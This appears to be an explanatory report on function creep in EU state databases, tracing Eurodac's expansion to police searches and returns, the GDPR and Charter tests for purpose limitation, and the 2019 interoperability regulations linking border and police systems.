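# Function creep in state databases and what it implies for government use of AI

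## What function creep is and what purpose limitation forbids

Function creep is the gradual spread of a data system to uses beyond its original purpose. Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, is a standard example. The EU built it to work out which member state had to examine an asylum claim. Lawmakers later let police search it in criminal investigations, so police could look for suspects among people who had given their fingerprints to ask for protection. Menezes Queiroz (2019), in *The Impact of EURODAC in EU Migration Law*, argued that such changes lead states to treat irregular migration, asylum seeking and crime as one problem, a merger that some scholars call "crimmigration".

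A secondary use of data is any use for a purpose other than the original one. Many secondary uses are harmless or good, such as studying disease with hospital records. "Function creep" is a narrower term that implies criticism. It is applied to state databases more than to most others, because people usually cannot refuse to appear in them.

### Koops's definition

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noted in *The concept of function creep* (2021) that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had examined the concept. He defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data.

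A system's "proper activity" is what it ought to do, out of all the things it could do. An unsigned entry titled *function creep*, on a Utrecht digital ethics site, gives the example of a hammer, whose function is to hit nails, although someone could also crush a skull with it. A state database's proper activity usually comes from its founding law or from what officials told people when they collected the data. Calling an activity "proper" is therefore a judgment, and people can disagree about who gets to make it.

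A change is "imperceptibly transformative" when it turns the system into a different kind of thing while each step looks like more of the same or, in Koops's terms, when it appears linear but is not. Each step may be entirely public, such as a vote in parliament to give one more agency access, even though the transformation is hidden. Some definitions of function creep are stricter. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes it as expansion without an explicit decision. That would exclude Eurodac, where lawmakers decided openly, and most of the other well-documented European cases. Koops's wording is more useful here because it covers them.

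"Contestable" follows from the rest of the definition. If a system has changed in kind and nobody has acknowledged it, people have good reason to demand the debate that never took place, even if the new use may turn out to be acceptable.

This is also how Koops separates creep from ordinary innovation. Both add to what a system does, but creep causes concern partly because of the change itself and partly because those responsible have not acknowledged that it is transformative and needs discussion. Better software that helps an asylum office spot duplicate claims is innovation, but it becomes creep if burglary detectives start using it and the change is presented as a minor extension of access. A slightly awkward consequence is that the same new use could count as creep in one country and as legitimate reform in another, depending on how openly each government argued for it.

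Swedish surveillance law illustrates how a transformation can escape notice. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces the change through decades of legislative papers. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of foreigners whom the state believed to belong to terrorist organisations but could not deport because they would be in danger on return. This usually affected no more than three people a year. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the power to other people but called further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 a new law gave the Security Service a much wider preventive mandate, and the government defended it by citing the 1970s law as a precedent. A 2012 law gave law enforcement agencies access to past communications metadata,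 including phone locations. The agencies could authorise their own requests until 2019, when that power moved to prosecutors after a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

At each stage the government could point to the previous one and say that nothing exceptional was happening. Legislators also reused the same assessment of how sensitive metadata were, almost word for word, while the data changed from lists of numbers dialled on a landline to minute-by-minute location.

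Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep from safeguard rollback, in which the purpose stays largely the same but the protections around it weaken. When Sweden let its signals intelligence agency tap fibre-optic cables in 2008, the government responded to a public outcry by barring the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. In 2013 it let them direct collection but, to compensate, banned them from receiving intelligence about ongoing criminal investigations. In 2019 it replaced that ban with a looser rule that let the police and the Security Service receive the material but not use it within criminal investigations. Rollbacks are technical and attract little attention, so they are easy to miss if one looks only for new purposes.

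*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* identifies another gap in the concept of function creep. A system can keep its overall role but shift its emphasis, for example from supporting welfare claimants to controlling them. This isn't function creep, because the system hasn't expanded beyond its role, but the people in the database may feel the change just as much.

### The objection that creep is normal

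In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Arif Kornweitz argues that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, not a deviation, because developers build them to be repurposed. A system that controls entry to company grounds can also track attendance or check whether workers are wearing masks. On this view, calling such changes "creep" wrongly implies that somebody had the system under control until something went wrong. Kornweitz adds that a system's "purpose" reflects the norms of whoever had the power to define it.

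The essay's main example is the World Food Programme, which registers aid recipients' biometric data in a database called SCOPE. When the programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the mere possibility of such a use still put the workers in danger.

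That example shows that a database can endanger people before anyone misuses it, but it is weaker as evidence about function creep because the system's use had not changed. Kornweitz also presents Koops's definition as tying creep to a system's technical properties. This seems unfair, because "proper" and "contestable" are both judgments that people make about a system. Kornweitz and Koops could agree that new uses are routine, but they disagree about whether the original purpose is a useful standard for judging those uses. For a state database it usually is, because a statute or an official notice sets out the purpose. Kornweitz's objection has more force against a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many different tasks on instruction, because nobody built it for one task.

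The two views lead to different advice on prevention. As Kornweitz reports it, Koops wants the people in charge of a system to regularly assess how it is working and discuss the effects of possible creep. If creep occurs, they should argue that the change fits the system's purpose and, where needed, make the change more acceptable. The legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou would build the limits into the software, so that a predictive policing system pauses when a use looks incompatible and waits for a human to clear it. Kornweitz objects that a pause can itself harm people, such as someone who can't get documents from an office until the processing finishes.

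Kornweitz proposes looking for creep to find out where a system fails and for whom. The model is a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that scored patients' health risks. The researchers analysed the scores by race, a variable the algorithm did not include, and found that the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending as a measure of need. This kind of work exposes harm but does not stop an agency from putting data to a new use. If repurposing is normal, it is more practical to set limits before collection starts, and to collect and keep less data.

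### Purpose limitation, step by step

The main legal barrier to function creep in Europe is purpose limitation, which forbids an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose from using them for an incompatible one. The principle begins with a fundamental right in Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires anyone who processes personal data to do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with either the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. An independent authority must check compliance.

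The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets the purpose limitation rule for companies and most public bodies. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. A different purpose can still be compatible. Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards.

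For other new purposes, Article 6(4) contains a list of factors that the organisation must weigh, which the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection regulator, also sets out in its guidance. Applied to a police search of asylum fingerprints, they look like this:

- **The link between the old purpose and the new one.** Deciding which country handles an asylum claim has little to do with solving a burglary.
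- **The context of collection**, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation. Asylum seekers have no real choice about giving their fingerprints.
- **The nature of the data.** Biometric data that identify a person get extra protection under the GDPR, as do data on criminal convictions.
- **The possible consequences for the person.** A search may turn an applicant into a suspect.
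- **The safeguards**, such as encryption or replacing names with codes. These reduce the risk of a leak, but a police search only works if it ends in a name.

A police search would probably fail this test. The United Kingdom, now outside the EU, has its own version in Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which begins with the same two factors, how the purposes are linked and in what context the data were collected.

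However, the compatibility test does not apply if the person consents, or if the new use rests on an EU or national law that is a necessary and proportionate way of protecting certain public objectives. Those objectives include national security, the fight against crime, taxation, public health and social security. A legislature can therefore authorise a use that would fail on every factor above, and it does not always need a new law for each database. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* cites two standing provisions of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which cover further processing to help investigate crime, protect national security or obtain legal advice.

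The European Union has separate rules for police data. *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, applies when police, prosecutors and similar authorities process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Article 4 repeats the ban on incompatible use but omits the GDPR's list of factors. Authorities may reuse data for another law enforcement purpose if the law authorises them to process the data for it and the processing is necessary and proportionate. Under these conditions, police can use data from a fraud inquiry in a drugs inquiry. De Hert and Sajfert (2021) examined what this different definition of purpose limitation means for big data policing, where police analyse large volumes of data together. The campaign group EDRi argued in its *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026) that ever-expanding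 surveillance powers call into question whether the EU's data protection framework is robust enough.

### The test a new law must pass

A law that opens a database to new users still has to comply with the Charter. The right to data protection is not absolute, but under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights' *Article 52*, paragraph 1, any limitation on it must meet several conditions:

1. The limitation must have a basis in law. An internal instruction or an informal arrangement between agencies is not enough.
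2. It must respect the essence of the right, so it cannot empty the right of content.
3. It must genuinely serve an objective of general interest, or protect other people's rights.
4. It must be necessary. If a less intrusive measure would work as well, the state has to use that one.
5. It must be proportionate, meaning that the interference is no greater than the aim justifies.

Most disputes concern necessity and proportionality. Searching asylum fingerprints in a murder case, after searches of the police's own databases have failed, is much easier to defend than searching them routinely over a stolen bicycle. Lawmakers therefore often set access conditions that an authority must meet before it searches, such as that the crime is serious or that an independent body has approved the search.

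Purpose limitation stops an agency from repurposing data on its own authority, but the state can still do so through legislation, and the argument is then about whether that legislation is justified. Kornweitz sees this as a basic weakness, since broad security mandates let police and intelligence agencies override the principle. Naarttijärvi, by contrast, considers the courts' proportionality reviews the main limit on government ambitions so far, but observes that judges tend to put great weight on safeguards instead of ruling out surveillance measures. Later rollbacks are therefore a serious problem, because a government can win approval for a power with strict safeguards and then loosen them.

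### Templates, matches and hits

Several of the most disputed databases hold fingerprints or facial images. Software extracts measurable features from each image and stores them as a **biometric template**, and computers compare these templates rather than the pictures themselves. A fingerprint template typically records the position and direction of points where ridges end or split. A face template is a long string of numbers that a trained model calculates from the image.

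The software calculates how similar two templates are and reports a **match** if the score passes a threshold the operator has chosen. A lower threshold finds more of the right people but also produces more false matches. A **hit** is a match between the data an official searches with and a record in the database. A hit means that the two templates are similar enough to pass the threshold, so someone still has to check whether they come from the same person. It is not evidence that the person has committed a crime.

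An error rate that is acceptable for checking identity can be unacceptable for finding suspects, because searching a larger database produces more false matches. At a border gate, the system compares a traveller with one passport photo. A police search for an unknown suspect may involve comparisons with millions of records. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, a search through five million records would produce five false matches on average, even if the suspect is not in the database.

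Templates also allow an agency to change a database's function without collecting anything new. The agency can run new software over photographs it took years earlier for identity documents and use them to identify strangers. A safeguard that only controls what an agency may collect will not cover this change, because the records are the same as before.

### Questions to ask about each case

Five questions help to establish whether a database has crept, and how:

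- **What was the original purpose?** The founding law is the best evidence, along with what officials told people at the time of collection.
- **What changed?** It may be the users, the permitted purposes, the links to other systems or the power of the search tools.
- **By what route did it change?** A legislature may have amended the law, or an agency may have reinterpreted an existing one. Sometimes engineers simply connected two systems or installed better software.
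- **Which safeguard was in place?** Examples are an access condition, a deletion deadline, an independent supervisor or a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- **What happened to that safeguard?** A court or regulator may have enforced it, officials may have ignored it, or lawmakers may have removed it once it got in the way.

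## Eurodac: asylum fingerprints opened to police and used for returns

Eurodac's purpose has changed substantially twice since it began operating in 2003. It supports the EU's Dublin rules, which often assign an asylum claim to the state where the person first entered the EU without permission or first applied for asylum. When someone applies, officials take their fingerprints and send them to the central database, which compares them with the prints already there. If a person who applies in Germany was fingerprinted in Italy a year earlier, the German officials get a match and can ask Italy to take over the case.

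### Three laws

The first Eurodac regulation, adopted in 2000, served only to support the Dublin rules. *Resistance is futile* (Peers, 2024) explains that the 2013 regulation that replaced it kept that purpose but also let police and Europol, the EU's police agency, search the database. The 2013 law also extended fingerprinting to people seeking subsidiary protection, a status for those who are in danger but do not qualify as refugees. However, it cut the storage period for people caught crossing a border irregularly from two years to 18 months.

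The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), which has applied since 12 June 2026, lists ten purposes. Eurodac now has to serve:

- the asylum system, including the Dublin rules
- EU resettlement and humanitarian admission
- the control of irregular immigration, including identifying people who are staying without permission
- the protection of children
- police investigations
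- the identification of people through a data store shared with other EU systems
- the EU's travel authorisation system
- the EU's visa database
- statistics for policy making
- temporary protection, the emergency status that the EU first used for people fleeing Ukraine.

An annex pairs each provision with its predecessor in the 2013 law. Seven of the ten purposes have none.

| | 2000 law | 2013 law | 2024 law |
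|---|---|---|---|
| **Purposes** | Dublin rules | Dublin rules, police access | Ten |
| **Minimum age** | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| **Data** | Fingerprints, sex, registration details | Same | Adds facial image, name, nationality, date and place of birth, identity documents, security flag |
| **People on file** | Asylum seekers, irregular border crossers | Adds applicants for subsidiary protection | Adds people staying irregularly, people rescued at sea, resettled people and, from June 2029, people with temporary protection |
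| **Storage, asylum seekers** | Ten years | Ten years | Ten years |
| **Storage, irregular crossers** | Two years | 18 months | Five years |
| **Police access** | None | Terrorism and serious crime, after failed searches elsewhere | Same crimes, looser search order, searches by name |
| **Police access to recognised refugees' records** | None | For three years after recognition | Until deletion |
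| **Transfers outside the EU** | None for returns | None for returns | Allowed in order to identify and document people for return |

Each revision of the Eurodac law has weakened the protection of recognised refugees' data. Under the 2000 law, the system blocked a person's data once a state recognised them as a refugee. The 2013 law let police search those records for three years, and the 2024 law lets them search until the record expires. Peers describes the records as deleted after the three years under the 2013 law, but *The Transformation of Eurodac from an Asylum Tool into an Immigration Database* (Vavoula, 2024) and eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, describe them as kept but blocked to police.

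### The dispute over police access

In 2005, the European Commission argued that security authorities should be able to search Eurodac when they had a substantiated suspicion that the perpetrator of a terrorist or other serious offence had applied for asylum. It added that because the database registers people with a clean criminal record, the threshold for searching it must "always be significantly higher" than for a criminal database. The European Parliament and Council still cite this passage in the preamble to the 2024 law.

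The Commission proposed police access in 2009, withdrew the proposal and made a new one in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, objected in opinions in both years that the Commission had not provided evidence that police needed access. Article 52 of the Charter requires such access to be necessary. Police could already search their own fingerprint files and, under a 2008 EU decision, those of other member states. To meet the requirement, the Commission had to show that serious cases would stay unsolved unless police could also search asylum seekers' prints.

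Legislators gave police access to Eurodac in 2013, subject to conditions. A police unit had to submit a reasoned request in a specific case of terrorism or other serious crime. It could search Eurodac only after searches of its national fingerprint files and the other member states' systems had failed to identify the person. It also needed reasonable grounds to believe that the Eurodac search would help substantially. A separate "verifying authority" checked that these conditions were met before anyone ran the search, and the law banned systematic comparisons.

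The verifying authority is a weaker check than a judge. Under the 2024 law, which keeps the arrangement, it must be a body that fights terrorism or serious crime. It may belong to the same organisation as the investigators but must not take instructions from them on the outcome. In an urgent case, it can run the search first and check the conditions afterwards. If it finds that the search was unjustified, the authorities must erase what they received.

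In the 2024 preamble, legislators call police access "a further development to the original purpose of Eurodac". This is close to what Koops meant by function creep, since the phrase presents a new kind of use as an extension of the old one. They concede more openly that the original purpose did not require the system to match fingerprints found at crime scenes.

### Looser conditions since June 2026

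Most of the police changes in the 2024 law are safeguard rollbacks of the kind Naarttijärvi described in Sweden. For example, Vavoula points out that the 2013 law barred intelligence services from requesting searches, whereas governments can now designate them to do so. The drafters made this change by omitting the old exclusion from the new article, so someone reading only the new text would not notice the change.

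The rules on the order of searches are now looser in two ways. National police must still check other databases first, but they can now go on to search Eurodac even if they find a match. The reason given in the preamble is that some suspects use several identities. Police can also skip the earlier checks if the shared data store has already indicated that Eurodac holds a record on the person. Europol must normally still show that other systems failed to identify the person.

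Police can now also search by name or identity document, whereas the 2013 law limited them to fingerprints. The European Parliament and Council allowed this on the ground that investigators sometimes have a suspect's or victim's personal details but no biometric evidence. This may matter more in practice than the change to the search order, because investigators will have a name in many more cases than a usable fingerprint. Names are also less reliable identifiers, especially when officials in different countries have transliterated them differently.

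Police access to refugees' records affects a large part of the database. According to eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*, 1.63 million data sets were blocked to police, more than a fifth of the 7.1 million in the system. The final provisions of the 2024 law do not exempt records that were already blocked.

The security flag is new. After a security check, a member state must record that a person could pose a threat to internal security if the person is violent or unlawfully armed, or if there are clear indications of involvement in terrorism or certain other serious offences. The state must delete the flag if it concludes that the threat no longer applies. According to Peers, the Commission's reason for the flag is that people who pose a security risk cannot be relocated to another member state under the new Dublin rules.

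Vavoula objects that it is unclear whether an official will tick a box or write free text, and argues that such a vague field breaches the GDPR's accuracy principle. The law's wording suggests a tick box, since it provides for recording "the fact that" a person could pose a threat and lists the permitted grounds. Her stronger concern is that authorities might use the flag as a reason to reject an asylum claim, even though "could pose a threat" is a much lower standard than a conviction. The preamble still requires authorities to examine each claim individually, so the flag should not decide a claim automatically.

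### From asylum tool to returns tool

In October 2015, during a sharp rise in arrivals, member state governments endorsed a plan to explore extending "the scope and purpose of Eurodac" to returns, meaning the removal of people with no right to stay. The Commission proposed this in 2016 and added further amendments in 2020. Both proposals amended the existing law piecemeal, and Vavoula complains that this made the changes hard to follow. The Parliament and governments reached an interim agreement on the first proposal and kept it secret for years. The final law went through an ordinary public vote, but much of the bargaining that shaped it happened where few people could contest it.

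The official reasons fall under three headings:

- **Returns.** National authorities struggle to establish who people are, and a country will not usually take someone back without knowing that they are its citizen. Eurodac therefore now stores names and, where available, a colour scan of an identity document. The preamble adds that quicker identification should shorten the time people spend in detention awaiting removal.
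- **Child protection.** The Commission argued that fingerprints from the age of six would help to trace the parents of children who had become separated from them, and to find missing children.
- **Identification in general.** Facial images give officials an alternative when someone's fingertips are damaged or missing.

The European Parliament and Council kept a general ban on passing Eurodac data to countries outside the EU but made an exception for returns. A member state may transfer data only to identify a person or obtain a travel document for them. The state that entered the data must agree, and the person must have been told that their data might be transferred. The member state may not reveal that the person applied for asylum, and the foreign government gets no direct access to the database.

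These limits matter because a person who fled a government may suffer if that government learns where they are. According to the preamble, many countries of return lack data protection that the EU considers adequate, but states may still transfer data to them under an exception in the GDPR. Vavoula notes that the law does not restrict which categories of data a state may transfer and has no specific safeguard for children's data. A consulate that receives a request about one of its country's citizens may also guess why that person was in Europe.

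The child protection argument is hard to reconcile with the rules on taking the prints. The law forbids "force" against children but allows "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort where EU or national law permits it. Peers and Vavoula both find this contradictory. The prints of a six-year-old who applies for asylum will stay on file until the child is 16, and Vavoula doubts that children's biometrics remain reliable for so long. Police may use the data against a child under 14 only if they suspect that child of a serious offence and have additional grounds for thinking the data necessary to investigate it.

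Peers mainly objects that the Commission never carried out an impact assessment specifically for the Eurodac changes, and the accompanying staff working document added no detail. Without an assessment, it is hard to tell whether the changes pass the necessity test. Peers also doubts particular extensions. It is unclear why Eurodac has to cover future cases of temporary protection, since member states had managed protection for Ukrainians through a separate arrangement. The Schengen Information System, a database of police and border alerts, already held return decisions and entry bans. The scanned identity documents are probably the most useful addition for return officials, but their usefulness would justify a much smaller change than the one legislators made.

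In 2024, Peers could cite no ruling on the Eurodac regulations by the CJEU, the EU's highest court, so the court had not decided whether police access complied with the Charter.

### How often police used it

Police searches began in July 2015. The numbers from eu-LISA are small:

| Year | National police | Europol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 2016 | 326 | 0 | 326 |
| 2017 | 550 | 114 | 664 |
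| 2018 | 296 | 10 | 306 |
| 2019 | 449 | 0 | 449 |
| 2020 | 206 | 2 | 208 |
| 2021 | 446 | 20 | 466 |
| 2022 | 1,491 | 53 | 1,544 |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 | 2,109 |
| 2024 | 858 | 1,129 | 1,987 |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 | 1,103 |

The 1,103 searches in 2025 made up less than 0.1% of the system's traffic. About three-quarters of them used marks found on surfaces or objects, such as at a crime scene. Only nine member states ran any, and Germany and Austria accounted for 323 of the 362 national searches. Searches were similarly concentrated a year earlier, when Germany ran 761 of 858, according to eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics Report 2024*.

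National searches in 2025 produced 35 hits, including 16 for Hungary and 12 for Germany. These numbers cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Hungary got its 16 hits from only six searches, presumably because one search can match several records of the same person. The agency's breakdown by country also adds up to 27 hits, not 35. The agency publishes no hit count for Europol, which ran two-thirds of the searches.

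The low numbers may mean that the access conditions worked. Police had to try other databases first and justify each request, so they searched Eurodac rarely and usually with a trace from a real investigation. Or the need may have been overstated, as the EDPS had suspected. Italy and Spain each register more than 100,000 asylum applications a year, yet their police ran no searches in 2025.

The statistics are inconclusive because they exclude requests that a verifying authority turned down before they reached the database. They also do not show which crimes the hits helped to solve, and one hit in a murder case could matter a great deal. Technical obstacles may also explain part of the pattern, because a country could not search Eurodac until it had connected its police to the other member states' fingerprint systems.

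Neither explanation supports loosening the conditions. There was little reason to weaken the safeguards if they worked, or to widen police access if police hardly needed the database. The change would make sense if the old conditions had blocked searches that could have solved serious crimes. To show that, the Commission needed figures on refused or abandoned requests. The preamble gives no numbers and refers only to "increasingly complicated operational situations".

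Eurodac is used far more for immigration enforcement than for policing. In 2025 member states checked the fingerprints of 283,879 people found staying irregularly, a quarter of all traffic. Under the old law these checks were optional and served to establish whether another state had already handled an asylum claim, and the system did not keep the prints. The checks are now compulsory and the system stores the results for five years, which at the 2025 rate would add more than a million records within four years. The traditional use also remains very large. Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe* reports that Eurodac revealed more than 210,000 cases in 2025 in which an asylum seeker was already registered in another country.

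### Information creep

The 2024 law also applies to people who gave their fingerprints before it existed, which Vavoula calls "information creep". Officials told these people how their data would be used under the rules of the time, which have since changed. Someone who applied for asylum in 2019 may now face a return procedure that relies on fingerprints they gave for a different purpose.

At the end of 2025 Eurodac held 6.8 million data sets from asylum applications. The system keeps each for ten years, so records made under the old rules will remain until 2036. The new law requires authorities to tell people about the links between Eurodac and other EU databases when submitting a new data set, so someone who never has to give fingerprints again may never hear about those uses. However, authorities can transfer a person's data to their home country only if they have warned the person that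 this could happen.

The preamble itself gives a reason not to apply new uses to old records. It states that a law interfering with private life must be precise enough "to allow individuals to adjust their conduct". A person who gave their prints in 2019 could not have adjusted their conduct to a law passed in 2024. Even if they had known about the new uses, they could not have refused to give their prints, but they might have sought legal advice or asked what would happen if their claim failed.

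The old records contain fingerprints, the person's sex and details of where and when officials took the prints, but no name or photograph, so police cannot find them with the new name searches. Return officials can still use a fingerprint match to learn which country registered the person, and then ask that country for its file. The 2024 law also links all of a person's data sets in a single sequence, so one new encounter with the authorities can connect an old record to a name and photograph.

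### The new system since June 2026

The Dutch immigration service confirmed that the new Eurodac had an outage on 12 June 2026, the first day of the EU's new asylum and migration rules. According to Nieuws.nl's *Storing Eurodac op eerste dag migratiepact* (2026), the problem arose during an update that morning, and a spokesperson for the service thought several countries were affected.

It is too early to tell whether police search more often under the looser conditions, because the latest annual statistics cover 2025, when the old law still applied. Every two years, member states and Europol must report how many searches they requested, for which kinds of offence, and how many cases ended in a successful identification. The Commission must evaluate the whole system by June 2029, including whether police access has led to indirect discrimination against the people on file. This information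 would have been more useful before legislators widened police access.

Software cannot yet search the facial images in Eurodac. For now, the system stores them and sends them to officials only after a fingerprint match. The European Parliament and Council gave eu-LISA until 12 June 2027 to study whether facial recognition would be reliable enough for Eurodac, including for children, and required its introduction within a year of the study's conclusion. Member states are already collecting facial images for this purpose from people aged six and over, although nobody has yet established how accurate facial recognition would be in this database.

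## Linking the EU's border and police databases

Eurodac is one of six central EU databases that mainly hold data on people from outside the Union. For years the six had no general connection, so an official with access to two of them had to search twice, and a person could appear in both under different names without anybody noticing. In May 2019 the EU adopted two regulations to make the databases interoperable, which means creating the technical and legal links that let one search reach several of them.

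The other five systems are:

- The Schengen Information System (SIS), which holds alerts on wanted and missing people, entry bans, return decisions, and objects such as stolen cars. Authorities searched it almost 17.8 billion times in 2025, mostly through automated tools such as number plate scanners.
- The Visa Information System (VIS), which stores visa applications with the applicants' photographs and fingerprints.
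- The Entry/Exit System, which records when short-stay visitors enter and leave the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. It keeps biometric data for three years.
- ETIAS, a travel authorisation system. Once it starts, people who do not need a visa will have to apply online for permission to travel.
- ECRIS-TCN, an index of non-EU nationals with criminal convictions. It shows which member states hold a person's criminal record but does not contain the record itself.

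### Police access from the start

The EU designed the Schengen system and the criminal records index at least partly for law enforcement. The other four databases serve border, visa or asylum policy, and *Interoperability of EU Information Systems* (Vavoula, 2020) describes law enforcement as an "ancillary objective" of all four. Legislators have tended to add police access earlier in the life of each new system. Eurodac had been running for ten years when they opened it to police in 2013. The EU adopted a separate decision on police access to the Visa Information System (VIS) in 2008, the same year as the main VIS regulation. It wrote police access into the founding laws of the Entry/Exit System in 2017 and ETIAS in 2018.

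Police use of the Entry/Exit System is hard to call function creep in Koops's sense, because it was part of the system's proper activity from the start. Purpose limitation offers little protection, since the stated purposes already include policing. The Charter's necessity test still applies, but legislators had to apply it before the system had produced evidence about whether police needed the data.

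### The four components

*Regulation (EU) 2019/817* covers the border and visa systems. The companion Regulation 2019/818 covers Eurodac, the criminal records index and the police side of the Schengen system. Together they create four components, which eu-LISA builds and runs.

The European search portal lets an official search all six systems at once, along with Europol's data and two Interpol databases of travel documents. Each category of user has a profile that determines which systems the portal searches and which details it returns, so a visa officer and a detective who enter the same name may get different results.

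The shared biometric matching service holds templates of the fingerprints and faces in the underlying systems, except ETIAS, which collects no biometric data. A single comparison can cover all the templates, whereas each database previously needed its own matching software.

The common identity repository keeps one file per person, with names, dates of birth, nationalities, travel documents and biometric data from every system except the Schengen Information System. Other information, such as a visitor's border crossings, stays in the original system.

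The multiple-identity detector looks for people who appear in more than one system. It runs when an authority creates or updates a record, and stores a coloured link between records that match:

| Link | Meaning | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| White | Same person, with matching details or a legitimate reason for the difference | Authorities with access to both systems |
| Yellow | Unclear, and no official has checked it yet | The authority responsible for checking |
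| Green | Two different people with similar details | Authorities with access to both systems, if their search matches both records |
| Red | Someone is using several identities, or another person's identity or document, without justification | Any authority with access to at least one of the systems |

The repository and the matching service separate data from different systems by tagging each item with its origin, and access controls use these tags to limit who can see it. The databases used to be physically separate. Legislators must still change the law before a new group of officials can see the data, but engineers then only need to adjust the access settings.

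### One traveller's record

Suppose all the systems are running and a Brazilian nurse, Ana, plans a week in Lisbon. She applies through ETIAS and gives her name, passport number, education and occupation. Her identity and passport details go into a new file in the repository.

At Lisbon airport, a border guard takes the traveller's fingerprints and photograph for the Entry/Exit System. Her name and passport match those in her ETIAS application, so the detector automatically creates a white link. The repository adds the new data to her existing file.

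Two years later, Ana applies for a visa to work in Germany. She has since married, changed her surname and renewed her passport. The consulate takes her fingerprints, and the matching service finds the same prints in the Entry/Exit System under another surname. The detector creates a yellow link if its rules do not treat the two identities as similar. A visa officer must then check the link without delay, if possible with Ana present.

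If the officer accepts her marriage certificate, the link turns white and Ana receives a written notice with a reference number. If the officer wrongly concludes that she is using a false identity, the link turns red, and border guards in other countries can see it. The regulation forbids any legal consequence based solely on a red link, but border guards should take the data behind it into account when deciding whether she may enter.

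The detector can catch fraud, but its accuracy depends on what officials typed in years earlier. These databases have long contained misspelt names and guessed birth dates. Vavoula reports that authorities temporarily switched off the visa system's quality checks to speed up registration, even though the records stay on file for years. Citing the legal scholar Evelien Brouwer, she warns that combining such data can lead to false matches with serious consequences for the people concerned. The 2019 regulations introduce automated quality controls for incoming data, but Vavoula argues that the EU also needs procedures for correcting existing records.

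### Article 20: identity checks by police

Suppose a police officer stops Ana in Berlin and she has left her passport at home. Under Article 20, the officer may take her fingerprints on the spot and search the repository to find out who she is. The officer may do this if she has no credible identity document, if the officer doubts her document or the details she gives, or if she refuses to cooperate, even without any suspicion of a crime.

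Before its police can run these checks, a member state must pass a law that names the police forces concerned and sets out the procedure. The check must begin in the person's presence, and police may not search for a child under 12 unless it is in the child's best interests. If there is a match, the officer sees the person's identity and passport details but not which database they came from.

The permitted aims of these checks are combating illegal immigration and contributing to "a high level of security". In a 2018 opinion, the European Data Protection Supervisor called these aims too vague and said it was unclear whether a check would count as immigration control or law enforcement. This classification determines whether the GDPR or the less strict Law Enforcement Directive applies. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection regulators, warned that routine street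 checks could produce a very large number of searches.

Vavoula fears that police will choose whom to check by appearance, which would also affect EU citizens who look foreign to an officer. The regulation only requires member states to "take into account" the need to avoid discrimination, and it sets no limit on how often police may carry out checks. A quick check may spare someone a trip to the police station, and legislators tightened the Commission's proposal by adding a list of circumstances that justify a search. However, the list is so broad that national law will have to set the real limits, and the rules may differ greatly between countries.

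### Article 22: a search before the search

Article 22 applies to investigations of terrorism and other serious crime. Under the older rules, police had to meet the access conditions before they could search an immigration database. For the Entry/Exit System, ETIAS and Eurodac, these conditions usually included searching other fingerprint files first. Officials called this sequence of searches the "cascade" and complained that it was slow.

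Article 22 lets police search the repository first, but the search shows only which systems hold data on the person. To read a record, they must then request access under the rules of the system that holds it. For Eurodac, a match in the repository also lets police skip the cascade.

The regulation allows police to run this preliminary search only in a specific case and with reasonable grounds to believe that it will help. Vavoula's statement that they can do so without prior authorisation or specific conditions is therefore slightly overstated. But no independent body has to confirm beforehand that the requirements are met. Supervisors check the logs afterwards, at least every six months.

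Legislators describe the search as a "very limited interference" with data protection because it reveals no details from the record. The EDPS disagreed, since a match can reveal, for example, that a person is an asylum seeker. It wanted police to meet the full access conditions before running the search as well. The objection is strongest for Eurodac and weaker for the Entry/Exit System, where a match shows little more than that someone has visited Europe.

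A match also makes it harder for the verifying authority to refuse access. Vavoula finds it hard to believe that it would do so once it knew that a record existed. It could still refuse because the crime was not serious enough, but a match makes it much easier to meet the requirement that the database be likely to help. Under the regulation, police must normally follow a match by requesting full access to at least one of the systems, and must record why if they don't.

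The two steps can reasonably be defended because police who know where a record is do not need to search several databases full of other people's data. But the Commission, according to Vavoula, offered no cases in which the old procedure had blocked or delayed access that police needed, and an urgent procedure already existed. Between 2015 and 2017, police in only eight member states searched the visa database, and 83% of their almost 28,000 searches were made in France, Germany and Switzerland. This suggests that many countries had not used the old procedure enough to know whether it worked.

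### Is a link a new use?

The Commission argued in 2016 that fragmented databases left "blind spots", especially for police. Someone refused a visa under one name could apply for asylum under another, and no system would detect it. EU legislators accepted this reasoning and added that the new components would store no new personal data apart from the links themselves, and that officials' access rights would not change.

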